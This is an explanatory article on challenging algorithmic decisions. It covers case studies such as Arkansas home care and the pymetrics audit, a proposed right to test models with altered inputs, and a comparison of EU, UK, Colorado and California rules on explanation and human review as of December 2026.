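Thirty of the 43 cases have led to some change so far. All 30 changed a system or an institution, but the people affected also received money or got back what they had lost in only seven. One of those seven is doubtful, because the paper's summary of the case, a wage dispute at McDonald's, describes it as ongoing.

The figure of 30 out of 43 isn't a success rate, because Pi and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented, high-impact cases and drew partly on earlier research into decisions to discontinue algorithms. Unsurprisingly, many of the systems in their sample were abandoned.

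Thirteen conflicts ended in the year they began, ten of them with a real change. In August 2020 the UK's grading algorithm lowered almost 40 percent of A-level results, the school-leaving grades that universities use for admission. Students protested, and within days the government went back to the grades their teachers had given. That December, Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left frontline doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. In both cases it was easy to see who had been harmed and who was responsible, and a replacement was ready. Public pressure alone achieved much less where an organisation had money, a contract or its main business at stake. Google employees have protested since 2021 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the contract doesn't allow the company to withdraw.

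A victory in court can also take years to have any effect. People in Idaho sued over the secret budget formula in 2012 and won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace it. In March 2025 a judge held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was still unfinished in 2026.

### Seven years over home care in Arkansas

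In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services introduced a scoring tool called RUGs to set how many hours of help at home people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Almost half of them lost a large part of their care. Legal aid lawyers and some recipients sued.

The department used five of the six responses. Officials defended the tool as "much more objective" than human assessors, who might show favouritism, and pointed out that some people had gained hours. The department argued that recipients had to go through its own appeals before they could sue, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2017. It also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system. Pi and colleagues add that the department avoided scrutiny.

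Granting exceptions was an easy way to defend the tool, because each one went to a person who might otherwise have won a ruling for everybody. People without a lawyer got the same hours as before.

The lawsuits then forced the department to disclose how the algorithm worked. The algorithm assigned too few hours and ignored some medical conditions. A federal court ruled that the state had violated due process, and a separate state lawsuit invalidated the algorithm. In 2019 the department replaced it with another tool, ARIA. Litigation continued until a 2023 settlement, under which the state paid damages and had to explain any future cuts in detail.

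The recipients had most of what helps a challenge succeed: serious and visible harm, one clearly responsible department, lawyers, and a court that could compel disclosure. Their challenge still took seven years, and money paid in 2023 could not replace the help people went without in 2016.

### Testing a decision with altered inputs

Stewart wants people to be able to get evidence without suing. Under a proposed right to "counterfactual interrogation", anyone harmed by a decision in which software played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the software. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see how the results changed. Unlike with a counterfactual explanation, the person would choose what to change, rather than the organisation.

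For each version, she would receive a score, a range showing its uncertainty, and her rank among the applicants. She would not see the model's internal workings, its training data or anyone else's information. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour.

Imagine that the lender from the earlier example uses the same formula and still requires 12 points, but secretly subtracts 3 points from anyone who states her pay by the hour. An applicant earns $18 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $36,000, and has two missed payments. She scores 18 − 6 − 3 = 9, and the lender tells her that the missed payments were the reason. She runs three tests:

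| What she submits | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her original application | 9 | Refused |
| The same application under another name | 9 | Refused |
| The same pay, stated as $36,000 a year | 12 | Approved |
| One missed payment instead of two | 12 | Approved |

The third row shows that a change that shouldn't matter turned a refusal into an approval, which the lender's explanation left out. Under Stewart's rules, she could appeal on that basis. She could also appeal if such a change moved her rank by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the pass mark, or if at least three tests fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

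An appeal wouldn't automatically get her the loan. The lender might reply that hourly workers have less secure incomes, and someone would have to decide whether that justified the deduction. And if the second missed payment wasn't hers, she couldn't prove that from the last row.

It can be hard to say which changes shouldn't matter. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer gets a better score after replacing some older programming tools on her CV with newer ones. Stewart treats this as a change of wording, but an employer could fairly call it a difference in skills.

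This kind of test helped start the iTutorGroup case, after a woman the company had rejected applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. She didn't need any special right to do this, but most applicants can't safely send a bank or an employer a second, false application.

**Gaming.** Stewart is right that 50 tests are far too few to reconstruct a model with dozens of interacting factors, but simple models need fewer. If the applicant ran one more test with a different income, she could work out the lender's whole formula. Someone who knows that a score is a weighted sum of 50 factors can recover all the weights from the original score and 50 exact test results. The lender could prevent this by returning only "approved" or "refused". Those answers would still have exposed the rule about hourly pay.

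An applicant who knows the formula still can't change her past payments, and a lender can check her claims. Where the danger is greater, as in fraud detection, Stewart would deny direct access and let licensed representatives run the tests instead. People might also pool their tests, so the proposal allows only 10 a month across all of a person's applications. That limit is hard to reconcile with 50 tests in 30 days.

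Organisations could also cheat by using software that detects a test and performs better than usual, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. Regulators would need to run their own unannounced tests and compare the results with real decisions.

Scores can vary slightly at random. If this alone pushed 2 percent of tests over the threshold for an appeal, someone who ran all 50 tests would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating any test with a surprising result would remove most false alarms.

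Stewart expects few people to use the right, because only about 4 percent of Americans with active credit dispute their records each year. Stewart also estimates that the testing system would cost less than a tenth as much as running the software. The comparison with credit disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each, is optimistic. Deciding whether hourly pay is a fair reason to refuse a loan takes longer than checking whether a debt exists, which a clerk can do, and may need a lawyer.

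A confident applicant with a statistician in the family would get much more out of 50 tests than someone who struggles with the form. Stewart accepts this and notes that trained testers, not ordinary tenants, do most of the testing for discrimination in American housing. The proposal therefore includes a standard set of 10 to 15 tests run on request, a report in plain language, and publicly funded help. The standard set is probably the most valuable part. A regulator could also run it on a random sample of refusals, which would help people who never request the tests.

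### The pymetrics audit

An audit can test software on behalf of everyone the software judges, so that no individual has to test it herself. Kun presents the 2020 audit of pymetrics as accountability done well, although it included no debate between the two sides. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, who carried out the audit, describe it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

Employers that hired pymetrics had 50 to 100 of their best staff play twelve short games that supposedly measure mental traits. Pymetrics then trained a model to find applicants who played similarly. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on more than 10,000 other players who had given their race and sex, and checked that every group's pass rate met the four-fifths rule.

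The auditors asked five questions:

- Did the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
- Did the preparation of the data rest on assumptions that could make the test misleading?

The auditors read the code from seven pymetrics client projects, most of which the company had picked at random, and ran experiments with the complete data from one. The calculation was correct, and the models didn't use race or sex. The auditors tried but failed to produce a biased model that the test would miss. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review, which the auditors considered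 reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, with qualifications.

The questions they left out matter as much. They agreed beforehand not to challenge the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups, such as black women. They also did not check the company's yearly tests on real applicants or examine whether the games predict job performance.

The audit's independence is also open to criticism. Pymetrics paid for it, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The lead auditor signed an agreement not to work for a competitor, according to the auditors' page *Algorithm Audits*. Wilson and colleagues took precautions. Their university received the money as a grant before they delivered the results, they kept their tests secret from the company, and they retained the right to publish unfavorable findings. They also say that the company's authors did not write or alter the methods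 or results. But they assumed that pymetrics had given them representative code and data, and their only check was to watch an employee build a model.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the pymetrics audit much more thorough than an audit of HireVue, another hiring company, whose auditor had looked only at documents. But it criticised the pymetrics audit for not disclosing bias figures for the finished models. It also warned that auditors who depend on their clients for income have a reason to go easy on them. That applies less to academics with university salaries than to auditing firms, which need further contracts.

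Fortune (2026) reported in May that a new study of pymetrics had found "clear racial disparities in applicant outcomes". Harver, which now owns the company, did not respond to a request for comment. The audit may still have been accurate, because it established that the company tested each model on a pool of volunteers before release. A model can pass that test and still favour one group among the people who apply for a particular job.

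## What rights to an explanation and a review does the law give?

An applicant can't commission an audit of the hiring software that rejects her, so she depends on what the law makes the employer tell her. Suppose a woman applies in December 2026 for a job that requires twelve months of relevant experience. She has fourteen, but the AI system that screens applications misreads her CV, records four and ranks her near the bottom. A recruiter glances at the ranking and sends her a rejection.

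Whether she can discover the mistake depends on where she applied. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Colorado and California have written new rules for such decisions since 2024, but those in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027, a few weeks too late to help her.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, also includes credit scoring, school admissions and decisions about public benefits. Developers must build these systems to log events automatically. An employer that uses one must keep the logs for at least six months, have trained people with real authority oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is being used. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The act also covers developers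 outside the EU that sell their systems there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Even if fully applied, these duties would give the woman less than she might expect. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it, but they don't have to reopen her case if she objects. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, since CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract lasted for years.

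The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, and systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by the new deadline have until 2 August 2030. So in December 2026, the AI Act doesn't yet require the employer to keep a log or mention the software.

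### Can she use Article 86 before December 2027?

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask an organisation that used a high-risk system in a decision about her for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This right applies only if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

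In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call the right to an explanation under Article 86 the AI Act's only individual right in the strict sense. They argue that it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 applies whenever the software's output could substantially influence the result, so the recruiter's glance at the ranking would not defeat the woman's claim.

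She appears to be able to use Article 86 already. The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. An employer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, though this argument isn't conclusive because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

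The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start in December 2027. Apart from the act's outright bans, the whole regulation applies to the developers and users of these systems only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Any system that rejected someone in December 2026 was already in use before then, so a literal reading of Article 111(2) rules out her claim. She probably can't use her right, even though it is formally in force.

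The wording favours the employer, but a court could still decide otherwise, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption is meant to spare developers new requirements and certification for existing products, but an employer can explain one decision without redesigning anything. The literal reading also leaves Article 86 with nothing to apply to for sixteen months. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue, about a different part of the article, that one shouldn't assume legislators passed a rule that adds nothing.

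The exemption has no end date for private companies. An employer could keep using its 2026 software after the December 2027 deadline without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Developers also have a reason to release products before then. Companies update hiring software often, which may limit the effect, but someone would have to establish which updates were significant.

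When Article 86 applies, its value will depend on what counts as an explanation. "The system ranked you below the cut-off" describes the software's role but doesn't reveal that the CV was misread. The act's preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which suggests the employer should mention the four months. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also argues for a broad reading, using credit scoring to show that automatically generated explanations are inadequate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that each explanation come with a short card that includes the explanation's limitations.

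### What the GDPR gives her in the meantime

The woman's best option in December 2026 is an older right, under the GDPR, to a copy of her personal data, which applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. The copy should include the four months the software recorded, and she can then have that entry corrected. But the employer doesn't have to reconsider her application unless the decision was fully automated, in which case Article 22 gives her a human review.

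National data protection authorities enforce these rights and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The person affected can also go to court and claim compensation.

Regulators have treated Article 22 as a ban on fully automated decisions, with a few exceptions. Rijo notes that the European Commission tried to change this reading by proposing an amendment to the article. The amendment would let an organisation use the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision, which would help an employer that receives thousands of applications.

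This proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Act amendment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in May that the bill still had to go through the legislative process, and usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the expected agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part about automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An employer can now make a fully automated decision without relying on one of Article 22's exceptions, as long as it offers certain safeguards. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

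The employer must tell the woman about the decision. The other safeguards, including a human review if she asks, are much like those in the EU. The data protection regulator can fine the employer up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of turnover, and the woman can sue for compensation. The law doesn't set a fixed period for keeping records of the decision.

The change therefore matters less to someone with a misread CV than to someone who objects to automation itself. Both would lose the safeguards if the recruiter's glance counted as meaningful involvement. The woman could still request her data and find the mistake, but she couldn't insist that anyone reconsider her application.

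### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the effects of their systems. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

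Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. If the woman in Colorado applies again that month, the employer must notify her that it uses the software, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. If it rejects her, it must send her, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell her how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used.

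Colorado's law covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by ranking people, so a recruiter's glance at the output wouldn't exempt the employer. An employer also couldn't avoid the law by giving the software's score slightly less weight than an interview, as it can under New York City's hiring law.

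The explanation doesn't have to include the reason for the rejection. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the 2024 law would have required the principal reasons. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the state's draft rules, explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the employer recorded four months of experience when the job required twelve, they can question the record.

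The woman in Colorado can still request her data, correct factual mistakes in it and ask for a human review. By law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and may not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, such as the CV, which shows the fourteen months.

However, the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It has to review only those who ask, so if a company rejects 5,000 people and 5 percent ask, reviews of ten minutes each would take about 42 hours. That is reasonable for a company of that size, even if it might argue that the more than 800 hours needed to review everyone would not be.

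The employer must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that it complied with the law. The law's examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes. The law doesn't clearly require the employer to save the woman's score or the text the software extracted from her CV, which she would need to reconstruct the mistake.

Colorado did make it harder for developers and employers to blame each other. Developers must give employers the information they need to answer applicants, and must disclose if they withhold any. In discrimination cases, courts will divide the fault between developer and employer, and the law voids contracts that shift liability for one company's own discrimination to the other. It also states that developers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws when employers use their software as intended. Mobley has spent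 years trying to hold Workday liable in a similar way under federal law.

### Two days a week for the whole state

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice and carries a penalty of up to $20,000. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem if a fix seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030.

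The grace period makes sense for a small firm that misunderstands a new law, but an employer that sent no notices could also start sending them after a warning and pay nothing. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that overseeing hiring, lending, housing, education and other decisions across the state would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week.

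The attorney general also has to finish the detailed rules by 1 January. The office published a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and the comment period ran until at least 26 October.

A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court stopped the state from enforcing that law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. It bars enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In May xAI indicated that it would make a new request aimed at the replacement.

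### California's opt-out

California's privacy regulator wrote its rules under an existing privacy law, and the state approved them in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses must notify people before using software to make significant decisions about them. If the woman in California asks, her employer must explain the software's logic and how the employer used the output in her case. That explanation would probably help her more than Colorado's description of the software's role.

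However, California's rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If the recruiter knows how to interpret the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to change the result, the rules don't apply. A quick glance at the ranking shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules, but the woman couldn't tell from the rejection what the recruiter had done.

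California lets people opt out of automated decisions, with large exceptions. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. In that case an applicant may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

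The privacy regulator and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, with fines of up to about $8,000 for each intentional violation. Since October 2025, separate civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The employer should therefore still have the evidence from December 2026, although the new privacy rules don't yet entitle her to an explanation.

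| | EU | UK | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the new rules help her in December 2026? | Probably not, but the GDPR does | Yes, if fully automated | No | No |
| What she must be told | The logic of a fully automated decision; under Article 86, the AI's role in other decisions too | That the decision was automated, and its logic if she asks | The AI's role, within 30 days | That AI will be used, and its logic if she asks |
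| Records | Logs for six months, from December 2027 | No fixed period | Proof of compliance for three years | Hiring data for four years |
| Human review | On request, if fully automated | On request, if fully automated | On request, if "commercially reasonable" | Not guaranteed |
| Who enforces | Data protection and AI authorities | Data protection regulator | Attorney general | Privacy regulator and attorney general |
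| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | $20,000 per violation | About $8,000 per violation |
| Can she sue under these rules? | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes | No | No |

### Were the delays justified?

The EU's main argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards are supposed to spell out how a developer can show that its system is accurate, secure and well tested. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what was enough. The European Parliament and Council added that this would significantly raise costs, and that many national authorities didn't exist yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only five countries had formally notified a contact point for the act and three more were waiting for final national decisions, so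 someone with a complaint might have had nobody to take it to.

The Commission wanted to tie the new date to when the standards became available. Parliament and the governments insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. Fixed dates at least prevent an indefinite delay, though the standards could be late again.

Missing standards are a good reason to postpone testing requirements, but not notices. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant that it uses AI, or to save the system's output. The EU kept the August 2026 date for a similar duty, which requires companies to make clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot. So the woman has a right to know that AI is answering her questions about the job, but no right under the AI Act to know that it ranked her application.

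Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, complained about a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 law, and a small employer has to guess how much care a duty of "reasonable care" requires. A narrower law that takes effect may also protect people better than a broad one that the state keeps postponing. Legislators passed the replacement by an overwhelming majority.

But Colorado dropped the parts of its 2024 law that didn't depend on the applicant. Employers would have had to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law mostly relies on rejected applicants to read a notice, request their data, spot the mistake and ask for a review. Cigna expected few patients to appeal its denials, and there is little reason to expect job applicants, who can apply elsewhere, to be more persistent.

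### Who can enforce the right to an explanation?

These laws address some of the earlier failures fairly well. Notices make people more likely to learn about the software, and Colorado's definition of a human review would exclude signing denials in batches. Access to evidence is still weak. Colorado lets a company withhold trade secrets as long as it says it is doing so, whereas in the EU a court or regulator decides whether they can be withheld.

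Colorado's law also leaves out some of the people with the most at stake. It largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, so its explanation and review rights would do little for patients like Cigna's. It also excludes fraud-prevention technology that state or federal law requires, which might cover a system like the one that falsely accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan of fraud.

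The biggest gap in the American laws is that the woman can't enforce them herself. If the employer ignores her request for a review in Colorado, she can only complain to an office that has two days a week for such cases. She can still sue under older discrimination laws, and the notice may help her by naming the software and its developer. But those laws don't help her if the software misreads everyone's CV in the same way, because that isn't discrimination.

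Businesses have good reason to oppose private lawsuits. A missing notice might affect 50,000 applicants, and even $100 each would cost a company $5 million for what could be a clerical mistake. Companies might settle weak claims to avoid that risk, and small employers might stop using software that treats applicants more fairly than their recruiters do.

Regulators miss many violations, as New York City's did when enforcing its law on automated hiring tools. Americans in Clearview AI's database got a stake in the company through private lawsuits, partly because Illinois lets individuals sue over the misuse of their biometric data.

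Colorado could meet much of the businesses' objection by letting people sue for an order instead of money. A judge could make the employer hand over the record, explain the decision or carry out the review, and could award legal costs if the employer had refused without a good reason. The woman could get a person to review her CV, and businesses would not face claims for millions over a missing notice.
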